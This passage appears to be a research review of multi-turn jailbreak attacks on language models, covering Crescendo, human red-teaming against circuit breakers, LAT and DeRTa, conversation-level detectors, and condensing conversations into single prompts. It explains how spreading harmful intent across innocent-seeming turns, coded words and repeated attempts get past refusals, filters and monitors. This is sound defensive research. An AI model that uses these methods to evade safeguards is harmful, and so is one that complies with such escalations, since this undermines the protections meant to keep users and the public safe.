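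Crescendo was also fairly resistant to reminders. Two defences that wrap every user message in text telling the model to behave responsibly lowered the success rate on the harder tasks but barely affected several others, and giving the attacker more rounds or rewordings recovered some of the loss. Anthropic's warnings had almost stopped many-shot attacks on Claude 2.0. This could be because a reminder to look for harm helps more when the final question is openly harmful, as in a many-shot prompt, than when every message looks innocent. The difference could also arise because Anthropic's attack was fixed, while Crescendo could adapt to the defence.

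### Why the attack works, according to its authors

Russinovich and colleagues tested their explanation on Llama 2 70B, whose weights are public, with swearing as the forbidden behaviour. They measured the probability that the model would continue a friendly sentence with a particular obscenity, and found that it rose as they added angrier sentences to the context. Any language model should do this, with or without safety training, so the result is little evidence about refusal.

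In a second, more useful test, the researchers started with a three-message conversation that worked as a jailbreak. The first two messages asked for background on the subject, and the third asked for the forbidden text while only referring back to the word under discussion. The researchers then removed or changed messages and measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually begins its refusals.

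| Messages sent | Probability of complying with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second background request alone | 36.2% |
| Both background requests | 99.99% |
| Second background request, then the final request | 17.3% |
| Both background requests, then the final request | 99.9% |
| Both background requests, then a final request that names the word | Below 1% |

The last two rows are the study's best evidence against the length explanation. The two conversations have the same number of turns, almost the same number of tokens, and the same earlier replies from the model, yet changing a few words in the final message cut compliance from near certainty to almost nothing. If a three-turn context were enough to disable refusal, it would have done so in both cases. The result also counts against a simple context-learning explanation, since the model's earlier compliance was available as a precedent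 both times. It fits the spread-intent explanation, under which the attack fails once a single message shows what the attacker wants.

But spread intent can't explain the third row. The final request there was just as vague as in the successful conversation, and it still failed more than 80% of the time without the first background request. Something in the opening exchange made the later requests more acceptable, perhaps by presenting the topic as academic.

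The researchers also added the model's reply to the second message to the context one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance generally rose with each sentence, but not when a sentence reminded the model that the subject was controversial, though this also lengthened the context. Removing the most influential sentence didn't stop the probability from reaching 100%. A year later, Russinovich and Salem (2025) attributed the *Crescendo* jailbreak to the cumulative effect of the conversation, not to any one sentence.

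These tests are real experiments, because the researchers changed the messages and observed the result, but their scope is narrow. They cover one model from 2023 and one mild kind of forbidden text, and the three-message test uses a single conversation. The first word of a reply is also only a proxy for what the rest contains.

### Success within a handful of turns

Russinovich and colleagues also recorded the smallest number of turns in which Crescendomation reached each of 15 forbidden goals.

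| Model | Goals reached, of 15 | Average fewest turns | Most turns for any goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13 | 2.2 | 4 |
| Gemini Pro | 15 | 2.5 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 15 | 3.3 | 10 |

Of the 72 successes, 62 took three turns or fewer. These figures come from the best of ten runs, so a typical success probably took longer. The tool also deletes refused messages from the conversation. Thirteen successes took a single turn and so involved no escalation. They are better evidence that the model's refusal was weak for those goals than that conversations undermine refusal.

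Three turns of ordinary chat come to perhaps one or two thousand tokens, far fewer than the many-shot prompts that worked on Claude 2.0. Most of the newer models that Fu and colleagues tested still answered safely when a plainly worded request was placed in 64,000 tokens of book text. If token length explained Crescendo, safety training would have to stop working after a page or two. Kim and colleagues did see refusals weaken at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, but only after an instruction to ignore safety rules, which Crescendo does not use.

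Length in turns is harder to rule out. If developers trained refusal almost entirely on single exchanges, a second turn is already outside the training data. *ALTSTEER* (2026) includes a small test of this. It adjusts how models refuse, using a gate that opens when the model's internal state on reading a request points towards refusal. The gate opened for 93.0% of harmful requests asked on their own and for 89.5% when a harmless question and answer on a related topic came first, so the extra turn barely weakened the signal. The test covers only two turns and did not measure the model's answers. Together with Llama 2's refusal of the openly worded third message, it still suggests that refusal carries over to short conversations when the harmful request is plain.

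More direct comparisons support the same conclusion. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 multi-turn attack methods and ran controlled tests on some of them. It found evidence that success depends more on how deliberately the attacker organizes the harmful intent across turns than on matched increases in context length or the number of queries. This is evidence against both the length and search-budget explanations, at least for the attacks tested. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), a simulated user pursued harmful goals with three models. These conversations produced much more harmful answers than single messages that stated the whole goal. Spreading the intent across turns could explain that result, but the conversations were also longer and gave the user more chances, so this comparison is weaker.

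### What the model registers as the conversation grows

The spread-intent explanation implies that the model fails internally to mark the exchange as harmful. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) looked for this failure in Llama 3 8B, with and without a defence called *circuit breakers*.

Circuit breakers work on a model's *representations*, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token on the way to its output. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful exchanges and penalize it by

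loss = max(0, cos(h, h′))

where h is the original model's representation of a harmful exchange and h′ is the new model's. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes the new representation away from the one that used to produce harmful text. A second term keeps representations of harmless exchanges as they were. When it works, the model refuses or its harmful answer breaks down into nonsense.

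Circuit breakers reduced the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8% in their developers' tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful goals, with 20 attempts at each, and counted 54.2% as successes against the protected model and 64.2% against the original. The two studies used different attacks and judges, so the 3.8% and 54.2% figures are only roughly comparable. The comparison between the two models is fairer, and it shows that circuit breakers helped little against Crescendo. On six of the ten goals, the success rate changed by less than ten percentage points.

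To see how the models represented the conversations, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate classifier that reads representations and predicts a label. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges from the data used to train the circuit breakers.
2. They recorded the model's representation of every token in each reply, as a list of 4,096 numbers.
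3. They trained the probe on 80% of these tokens to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and tested it on the rest. It was right 99.7% of the time on the original model and 99.9% on the defended one.
4. They collected five Crescendo conversations that had succeeded against the defended model. They carried these out by hand, because the automated judges did not always agree with their definition of success.
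5. They gave the model the final harmful reply again and again, preceded by the last message only, then by the last two turns, and so on up to the whole conversation. Each time, they counted how many of the reply's tokens the probe labelled harmful.

The researchers kept the harmful reply the same and changed only the text before it. When only the last message preceded the reply, the probe usually labelled much more of it harmful than when the full conversation did. The share labelled harmful typically fell sharply when the researchers added one earlier turn and tended to keep falling as they added more, though one of the five conversations was an exception. With the full conversation in place, the reply looked more like the harmless training data than the harmful data. When the researchers replaced the whole conversation with one blunt statement of the goal, the harmful share rose considerably.

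This would explain why the defence did not transfer. It trained the model to break off when its representations resembled those of harmful single exchanges. In a Crescendo conversation, the same harmful words produce representations that resemble those of harmless exchanges, so they don't trigger the defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues think ordinary refusal fails for the same reason, because no prompt contains explicit harmful context and the model's representations stay in a benign region from one turn to the next.

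The near-perfect probe scores deserve some caution. The researchers split the data by token, so tokens from one reply could appear in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier. For the defended model, the probe was also separating the same data that circuit-breaker training had pushed apart. The probe had never seen a conversation, so a high score doesn't show that it can recognise harm in one. It faces the same kind of distribution shift as the defence it is meant to explain. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that it may be detecting some other difference between the training exchanges and the Crescendo ones.

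In a further test of the cause, the researchers pasted each conversation into a single user message. The probe results were nearly identical, and four of the five pasted versions still drew the harmful answer. The boundaries between turns therefore seem to matter little, though matched comparisons of one-prompt and multi-turn attacks test this more thoroughly. The result also counts somewhat against the simplest form of the spread-intent explanation, which predicts that a model will recognize the harm once all the parts are in one message. But the pasted message still never stated the goal plainly. In another test, the researchers stopped the model from attending to its own earlier replies. In some conversations, the probe then labelled more of the final reply harmful, as expected if the model's own concessions help the attack. In others, the change made little difference, and the researchers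 suspect that most of the effect came from the attacker's messages.

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached a partly opposite conclusion using three models and three automated attacks, including Crescendo. They measured representations of the attacker's messages instead of the model's final reply, and they looked for the difference between harmful and harmless content in conversations, not only in single prompts. On this measure, harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones as the attack went on. The direction separating them was only weakly related to the direction separating successful attacks from failed ones. They conclude that these attacks do not work by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm.

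Both findings could be right. A conversation may produce the signal in a different form, which a probe or defence trained on single exchanges would miss. The model could then detect the harm without refusing. If so, the spread-intent explanation needs changing, because the attack would hide the harm from the mechanism that triggers refusal but not from the model as a whole. Husieva and Alvarez suggest a simpler possibility, that later messages are more openly harmful and therefore easier to classify. The signal would then reflect more explicit text and explain little about why the model still complied.

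To control for length, their study also includes a condition with harmless filler turns before the plain request, matching the number of turns in a real attack. The signal was strongest in the full attack conversations, so its growth depends on what the earlier turns contain and not just on how many there are.

### Detectors that read the conversation

If harm is spread over several messages, a detector might do better the more of the conversation it reads. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested this with GradSafe, a detector built for single prompts. GradSafe pairs a prompt with a compliant opening such as "Sure" and computes the *gradient*, the change to the model's weights that would make that opening more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce gradients in a common direction, so GradSafe scores a prompt by how closely its gradient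 matches that direction.

They applied GradSafe to sliding windows of one or more user messages and gave each conversation its highest window score. They left out the model's replies because the detector is meant to stop an attack before the model answers. The attacks were 537 jailbreak conversations written by human red-teamers. Performance is given as *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

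With a three-message window on Llama 3.1 8B, the detector scored 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by another language model, which were short, polished and mostly about topics like cooking and travel. It scored 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public log of people using chatbots. The threshold that worked well on the artificial conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates or role-play that looked like an attack, and the researchers kept them in because real traffic contains them.

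A longer window made the detector worse. The next table gives its scores against the real conversations, with a separate column for 149 successful Crescendo attacks the researchers generated automatically.

| Messages read at a time | Human-written attacks | Successful Crescendo attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.32 |

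Sheta and colleagues attribute the decline to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the gradient away from the harmful direction. Chen, Wu and Hu saw something similar when they tested safety classifiers on a harmful passage surrounded by harmless encyclopedia text. But dilution can't be a general rule, because on Qwen 2.5 7B the detector barely beat guessing at any window size and did best when it was given the full input.

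The Crescendo column fits the spread-intent explanation unusually well. Scores below 0.5 mean that the detector rated messages from successful Crescendo attacks as less harmful than ordinary conversation, even though nobody had designed the attacks to evade it. The user's messages were formal and neutral, and the harmful material was in the model's replies, which were not part of the detector's input.

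The successful Crescendo attacks averaged 3.13 user turns, close to the counts in the Microsoft study. That average may be too low, because attacks that needed longer conversations were more likely to crash and drop out of it. The researchers launched 200 attacks, and the 51 without a recorded success all crashed because the attacker's prompt exceeded a limit of 8,192 tokens.

A monitor can still use the whole conversation, even though longer windows failed. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studied users who spread hateful content over a series of requests for images. Unlike GradSafe, which merges the messages into one score, a monitor that read the user's requests in order and judged their combined meaning caught most of these cases, with very few false alarms. According to the cybersecurity news site SC World, Microsoft took a similar approach to Crescendo, adding a filter that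 looks at the pattern of a whole conversation.

### What a causal test would need

The probe and detector results are correlational. Bullwinkel and colleagues show that a probe scores a harmful reply as more harmless when the conversation comes before it, and that the model produces the reply in that conversation, but not that the first causes the second. The innocent wording of the messages could cause both, and the model might comply even if its representations looked harmful. All five conversations were successful attacks, so the study can't show whether the shift is smaller when Crescendo fails. Husieva and Alvarez compared successful and failed attacks, but state that they have not identified a causal mechanism.

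A causal test would change the model's internal representation without changing the words, then check whether the model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) does this for single prompts, adding either a "harmfulness" direction or a "refusal" direction to the model's internal state while it reads harmless instructions. Adding the refusal direction generally produced more refusals, while adding the harmfulness direction sometimes produced none. The best layer for the change differed between models.

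Researchers could do the same in the final turn of a successful Crescendo conversation. If adding the harmfulness direction brought refusal back, the attack probably worked by keeping the model from representing the request as harmful. If only adding the refusal direction did, the model more likely represented the harm but still didn't refuse, as Husieva and Alvarez's results suggest. The test would need a random direction of the same size as a control, since any large disturbance can disrupt an answer, and harmless conversations to check that the change doesn't make the model refuse everything.

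Steering alone would not show whether length matters. To test that, researchers would have to replace the earlier turns with unrelated chat of the same number of turns and tokens, keep the final request fixed, and measure how often the model complies. The final request would have to make sense without the earlier turns, which is difficult with Crescendo because its messages usually refer back to the model's replies. Husieva and Alvarez used similar filler turns, but they ended with the plain request and measured representations, not compliance. An experiment that varied the content of the earlier turns and the wording of the last request independently would separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of a misleading one.

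## Human red-teamers against defences tested on single prompts

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that circuit breakers barely slowed Crescendo, but they used an automated attacker and only ten harmful goals. A year earlier, Li and colleagues at Scale AI ran a larger test with *red-teamers*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Li's team suspected that recent defences scored well because developers had mostly tested them against automated attacks that send a single message. So they asked experienced red-teamers to chat with four defended models, with no limit on the number of turns.

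### What the four defences change

All four defences start from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Li and colleagues left out defences trained against one particular attack, because these could look stronger than they are.

Two of the four defences rely on circuit breakers, which alter the model's representations of harmful exchanges. RR (representation rerouting) is the training described in the previous section, and CYGNET is a closed model from Gray Swan AI that works similarly. In its online chat, CYGNET also ends the conversation once it detects harm.

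Latent adversarial training (LAT) teaches a model to refuse while an adversary interferes with its internal activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a part f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and a part g, which turns activations into an answer. Training alternates between two steps:

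1. Find a small disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer ỹ as likely as possible, by minimising L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) over δ.
2. Adjust the weights so that the model gives the harmless answer y despite the disturbance, by minimising L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

L is a loss that falls as the given answer becomes more likely. The researchers hoped that attacking the activations would do more to remove whatever produces the harmful answer than attacking the input text would.

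Their safety data consisted of single harmful requests, but the training also helped against many-shot prompts. A many-shot attack, combined with an automated search for effective strings of characters, succeeded 16.5% of the time on the original Llama 3 8B Instruct. Plain refusal training cut this to 3.3%, and the full method cut it to 0%. This improvement would be unexpected if safety training worked only on prompts of the length it was trained on, although the attack was fairly weak to begin with.

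The fourth defence, DeRTa (decoupled refusal training), aims to make a model able to refuse at any point in its reply. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B Instruct refused attack prompts, the refusal came within the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice. A model that has begun to comply therefore tends to continue. In training, DeRTa puts a harmful answer, cut off at a random point, before the safe reply. It also trains the model to switch to a refusal at every position in the harmful answer.

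DeRTa, using 3,000 harmful requests as safety data, lowered the average success rate of six attacks on Llama 3 70B Instruct from 34.9% to 2.2%. It trains the model to refuse even partway through a single reply, but it does not add earlier turns of conversation to the training data.

### People and programs on the same 240 requests

Li and colleagues used 240 behaviours from HarmBench, leaving out questions about copyright. Each behaviour went through the following process:

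1. A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer, then rated the result as a failure, a partial success or a full success.
2. After a partial success, another red-teamer started from scratch without seeing the earlier attempt.
3. A reviewer checked any full success against HarmBench's criteria. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer started from scratch, and a different reviewer checked the result.
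4. GPT-4o judged the conversations that the reviewers had approved, and the researchers discarded any that it did not consider harmful.

Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. They could choose among three temperature settings, but they couldn't see the model's internals, edit its earlier replies or write the start of its answer.

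The automated side consisted of six attacks at HarmBench's default settings, each of which sends a single prompt. Four (AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer, PAIR and Zero-Shot) use only the model's outputs, while AutoPrompt and GCG also use its weights and gradients. The researchers combined the six into an ensemble, which succeeds on a behaviour if any attack does.

| Defence | Human red-teamers | Ensemble of six automated attacks | Best single automated attack |
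|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% (PAIR) |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% (PAIR) |
| DeRTa | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% (GCG) |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% in its developers' tests | 0% in its developers' tests |

On the three open defences, human red-teamers' attack success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the ensemble's. The human figures are probably underestimates, because GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved. Without that filter, the success rate on RR would have been about 58%.

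The abstract describes success rates above 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated attack. That description fits LAT and CYGNET best. On RR, people succeeded on only about half of the behaviours. DeRTa had already failed against the automated ensemble on more than two-thirds of them, so an attacker doesn't need a conversation to exploit its weakness. PAIR alone succeeded on 29.6% of behaviours against DeRTa here, compared with 2% in DeRTa's own test on the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct. Single-prompt results can therefore vary considerably with the model and the test.

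The 0% for automated attacks on CYGNET is its developers' own figure, because the researchers could not run those attacks on a closed model. The two tests used the same HarmBench behaviours but may have used different system prompts (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation), so the researchers warn against comparing the 0% directly with their 70.4%. The 70.4% counts the 169 behaviours on which red-teamers succeeded before the circuit breaker tripped. It excludes 17 more on which they succeeded afterwards, which was possible only because the version for software developers let the conversation continue.

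The defences also ranked differently against people. CYGNET looked safer than RR under automated attack, but human red-teamers jailbroke it more often. Some of that could be due to differences between the red-teamers, since the team assigned at least six to each defence but not always the same ones. Even so, the defence with the best automated score may not hold up best against people.

### Recovering knowledge that training had removed

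The researchers also tested *unlearning*, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that a jailbreak cannot elicit it. They used RMU, a method from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) that distorts the model's activations on hazardous text while keeping its behaviour on ordinary text close to the original. That paper reported that adversarial attacks could not recover the unlearned knowledge.

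For the human test, Li and colleagues applied RMU to Llama 3 8B Instruct and made 43 of the benchmark's multiple-choice biosecurity questions open-ended. The red-teamers had no technical background in the subject and found 30 minutes per question too short, so they worked without a time limit, for 240 hours in total. Their success rate was 39.6 points higher than that of the best single automated attack and 25.6 points, or about 11 questions, higher than that of the ensemble. It was still lower than their success rate on any of the HarmBench defences.

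This shows that RMU had hidden some of the knowledge without removing it. It is only weak evidence on whether refusal weakens with length, because RMU does not teach the model to refuse.

### What the turn counts can show

Among the successful attempts, 91.62% of those on HarmBench and 85.7% of those on the biosecurity questions took more than one turn. The researchers released 537 of the successful conversations as the *Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks* dataset. It contains 2,912 prompts, or about 5.4 per conversation.

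Those conversations are short, since Llama 3 8B has a context window of only about 8,000 tokens. If length explains these results, the relevant length is probably the number of turns, as with Crescendo.

The average also comes from incomplete data. The success rates imply about 685 successful HarmBench conversations, so at least 148 are missing from the release. The researchers removed conversations about many of the biological, chemical and cybersecurity behaviours for safety and legal reasons. The dataset also leaves out failed conversations, so it cannot show whether the chance of success rises with each message. Red-teamers described starting again after a refusal, so a five-message success may have followed several abandoned conversations that the dataset does not include.

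Their comments in an optional survey suggest that an extra turn sometimes helped the defence. Red-teamers wrote that LAT rarely cooperated again after refusing, and that one nonsensical answer from RR spoiled the rest of the conversation. They found DeRTa easier to persuade after a refusal. The first two observations fit Wolf and colleagues' theory, in which a refusal in the context makes later compliance less likely. However, the comments are impressions from only a few people.

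The 91.62% figure doesn't show that the attacks needed several turns, either. People who can send a second message after a refusal usually will, even if one well-written message would have worked. Besides condensing the conversations into single prompts, the researchers suggest a follow-up study that limits people to one turn, which would directly test whether several turns were needed.

### Other differences between people and programs

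The human and automated attacks differed in much more than the number of turns.

| | Human red-teamers | Automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | As many as time allowed | One prompt |
| Adaptation | Changed their approach to suit each defence | Fixed methods at default settings |
| Effort per behaviour | Up to three people with 30 minutes each | Six methods, each with a limited amount of computation |
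| Access | Chat window with three temperature settings | Outputs only for four attacks, weights and gradients as well for two |
| Checking | Human review, then GPT-4o | GPT-4o, then human review |

Two of the six programs had an advantage over the human red-teamers because they could use the model's weights. The checking process probably favoured the programs slightly as well, since GPT-4o rejected some successes that human reviewers had accepted. The people were better at adapting their attacks. PAIR rewrites its prompt after each failure, but none of the programs could identify a defence's particular weakness and invent a new kind of attack to exploit it.

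Effort is difficult to compare because the researchers limited people by time and programs by computation. Even so, three people starting from scratch have three chances to find an attack that works. The researchers acknowledge most of these differences. They add that real attackers could spend more than 30 minutes, that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, and that the red-teamers varied in skill. They ask readers not to treat the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that people are better attackers.

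Another problem is that many of the successful tactics don't depend on a conversation. Red-teamers labelled each success with one of seven main tactics. Only one, a series of messages that seem harmless in isolation, necessarily takes several turns, and it resembles Crescendo. The other six include asking directly, disguising the harmful content and presenting the request in a sympathetic setting, all of which fit in a single message. Direct requests worked against all four defences. Li and colleagues say many of the tactics are optimized for several turns, which may be true of how people used them, but that doesn't make the turns essential.

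The study also has no human success rate for Llama 3 8B Instruct without a defence. If people could jailbreak the undefended model on nearly every behaviour, RR's 51.7% would be a real improvement. The red-teamers disagreed about how much LAT helped. One found it only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, while another called it stronger than most models they had worked with.

### Stronger programs and single-message contests

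A year later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave automated attacks more of the advantages that human attackers had. It tested 12 defences, including circuit breakers, with attacks adapted to each one. Against circuit breakers, the attacker was a language model without safety training that was given the methods section of the defence's paper. It proposed a prompt, received the target's reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds in each of 32 sessions per request. Reinforcement learning improved the attacker between sessions.

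This attack reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench. Li and colleagues' six programs together had reached 8.3% against RR, and their red-teamers 51.7%. The new attack had more access than a chat user, because its score depended partly on the probability that the target gave to a harmful text. The two teams may also have used different versions of the defended model. But the attack apparently sent each proposal as a fresh prompt, so it did not need a long conversation with the target. The low automated scores of 2024 probably reflect how weak those attacks were more than how safe the models were on single prompts, which supports the search-budget explanation.

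Nasr and colleagues also compared people with an automated search on *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. This is a different problem from jailbreaking, but people and program alike had to attack through a single piece of text, which took away the human advantage of several turns. More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and the search was tested on 29 of the same scenarios. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries each.

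Much of that gap comes from counting hundreds of people as one attacker. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, six percentage points more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. People can therefore beat a program without a multi-turn conversation, but the size of their lead depends heavily on how many of them are trying. Li and colleagues used at most three people per behaviour, so pooling should have mattered less in their study.

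### Newer models and the price of persistence

More recent contests with many participants show how much repeated attempts matter. Most of them, like the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, tested attacks on AI agents, so they don't measure refusal in long conversations. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The researchers then tested models on a selection of these attacks. With one query per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models.

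That increase is roughly what repeated independent attempts would produce, since a 20% chance of success per query gives an 89% chance of at least one success over ten queries. A model can therefore seem fairly safe on one attempt and unsafe on ten without anyone extending the conversation.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) tested 13 newer models, including members of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in 271,588 chats, a rate of 3.2%. They usually tried an attack several times before submitting it for judging, so the rate per submission was higher, at 12.8%. Neither rate is directly comparable with those in Li and colleagues' study, which counted each behaviour once, however many messages the red-teamers sent.

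Some training does seem to make models harder for people to attack. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 red-teamers attacked GPT-5-Mini on tasks that test whether a model follows the highest-priority instructions when instructions conflict. They were paid for successes and could refine their attacks.

| Model | Success rate of human attackers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini after further training | 11.7% |
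| The same, with a monitor that checks its output | 7.1% |

The red-teamers also made more attempts per task against the two protected versions, so lower effort doesn't explain the drop. But the tasks came from the same collection that the researchers built for training, which may have made it easier for the trained model to resist attacks on them. The result shows that training can protect a model against people who adapt their attacks, at least on familiar kinds of tasks.

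*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which layers of protection had a similar effect. About 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had defences at several steps.

Another way to measure a defence is by how long an expert needs to break it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for *universal jailbreaks*, which work across many harmful requests, and says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found them in every system it tested. However, finding one for biological misuse took 40 times longer on one model than on another released six months earlier. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, says the time rose from roughly 10 minutes to 7 hours. The successful red-teamers in Li and colleagues' study needed 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending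 on the defence, but they only needed an answer to one request.

The improvement does not seem to come automatically with more capable models. Davies reports that scores on capability benchmarks explain only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, and he attributes the gains to the effort companies put into safeguards. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that scale alone would not solve the problem. The safeguards are also uneven, taking about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful content.

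## The same attack in one prompt and in several turns

Li and colleagues' study left open whether their red-teamers needed several turns. To find out, researchers have to keep the harmful request the same and change only the form of the attack. A conversation splits the attacker's words across messages, with the model's replies between them. It also lets the attacker read each reply before writing the next message, and try again after a refusal. An attacker who sends only single prompts can also do this by opening a new chat each time. A comparison therefore isolates the effect of turns only if both attackers get the same feedback and the same number of tries.

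### One text, sent whole or in pieces

In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to change only the form of an attack. They disguised harmful requests with a simple code in which harmless words stood for harmful ones, and put the key and the coded request into one prompt. They then cut the same text into short messages and sent them one at a time. The user's words were nearly identical in both forms, and the researchers did not adapt the attack to the model's answers. The only difference they could not remove was that the model replied between the short messages.

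The researchers ran 382 of these attacks across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and labelled the answers by hand. The single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the split versions 24.1%.

Gibbs and colleagues put more weight on how often an attack worked in one form but not the other. Of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single prompt. For GPT-3.5, by contrast, a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single prompt and none worked only over several turns.

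Chance alone can produce much of this, because the researchers ran each form once. Suppose an attack has the same probability p of succeeding in either form. Among attacks that succeed at least once, the share that succeeds in only one form is then

2p(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − p)²) = 2(1 − p) / (2 − p)

If an attack works two times in three in either form, and each form is tried once, chance alone will make half of the successful attacks work in only one form. The Opus result is better evidence because the differences mostly go in one direction, but its percentages probably come from 12 successful attacks, of which five worked only when split across turns and one only as a single prompt. Six coin tosses split at least that unevenly about one time in five. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge the problem of single runs but doubt that chance explains the whole effect.

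Some models also failed to decode the request. GPT-3.5 understood 25% of the single prompts and 17% of the split ones. Among attacks that the model understood, 28.7% of single prompts and 36.1% of split ones succeeded. Gibbs and colleagues take this as a sign that split attacks could be stronger against more capable models. But the filter removes different attacks from each group, so the two rates cover different sets of requests. For this attack, sending the text in pieces added between three and seven percentage points to the success rate.

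The researchers also put separate filters in front of the models, and their own filter stopped the split attacks more often than the single prompts. When the filter ran on GPT-3.5 and checked each message alone, 5.2% of the split attacks got through, compared with 27.2% of the single prompts. When it ran on GPT-4, the figures were 0% and 14.1%. This is probably partly because an attack counted as blocked if the filter flagged any one of its messages. Splitting an attack gives such a filter several chances to catch it, so extra messages can help the defender as well as the attacker. They also give the filter more chances to flag a harmless conversation by mistake. The GPT-4 version flagged 2% of harmless coded conversations, but 36% of harmless ones that contained alarming words.

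### Human conversations condensed into one prompt

In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) condensed the 537 published conversations from Li and colleagues' study into single prompts. Their method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), uses three fixed rules to combine all the user's messages in their original order, and leaves out the model's replies. They sent both versions to four models, none of which was among the defended models that the red-teamers had attacked.

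GPT-4o judged the final answers with StrongREJECT, a scoring scheme that rates how useful an answer would be to someone with harmful aims. Its published formula is

score = (1 − r) · (s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. Ha and colleagues counted a score of 0.25 or more as a success, because that cut-off agreed best with two experts' labels. Under the formula, an answer that rates 2 out of 5 on both scales just passes.

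| Model | Original conversation | Each condensed version alone | Best of the three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2%, 81.4%, 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2%, 87.3%, 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2%, 62.6%, 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8%, 87.5%, 88.8% | 95.9% |

The headline claim that condensed prompts beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 points comes from the last column, where the single-prompt attacker gets three tries and the conversation gets one. With one try each, the condensed prompts succeeded more often in six of the twelve cases and less often in the other six. Their success rate averaged 78.5%, against 76.8% for the conversations. On a stricter measure, the share of answers with a perfect score of 1, the condensed prompts did worse in ten of the twelve cases, possibly because the model has to answer several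 questions in one reply and gives less detail on each.

Even so, the result counts strongly against the number of turns as the cause. If refusal failed because safety training covered only single exchanges, turning the attack back into a single exchange should have restored refusal, and it mostly did not. The single prompts were also shorter, averaging 1,096 tokens against 2,732 for the conversations with the model's replies included. Without those replies, the model had no earlier concessions of its own to imitate, which counts against the context-learning explanation for these attacks. The selection of conversations should, if anything, have favoured the multi-turn form, because each had already worked in that form on some other model. The result agrees with Bullwinkel and colleagues' smaller test of pasted Crescendo conversations.

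Llama 3 70B is a partial exception. All three condensed versions did four to eight points worse on it than the conversations, so the turns or the replies may have helped the attack a little there.

A condensed prompt is still very different from a short, direct request. It is about a thousand tokens long and contains the background, framing and intermediate questions that a skilled person developed while trying to get past a model's refusals. Safety training may not have covered its layout. The harmful goal may also still be split into pieces, though a small result from the same study suggests that putting the pieces side by side makes them somewhat easier to recognise. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, rated 66% of the original conversations as safe, but 57% to 59% of the condensed prompts.

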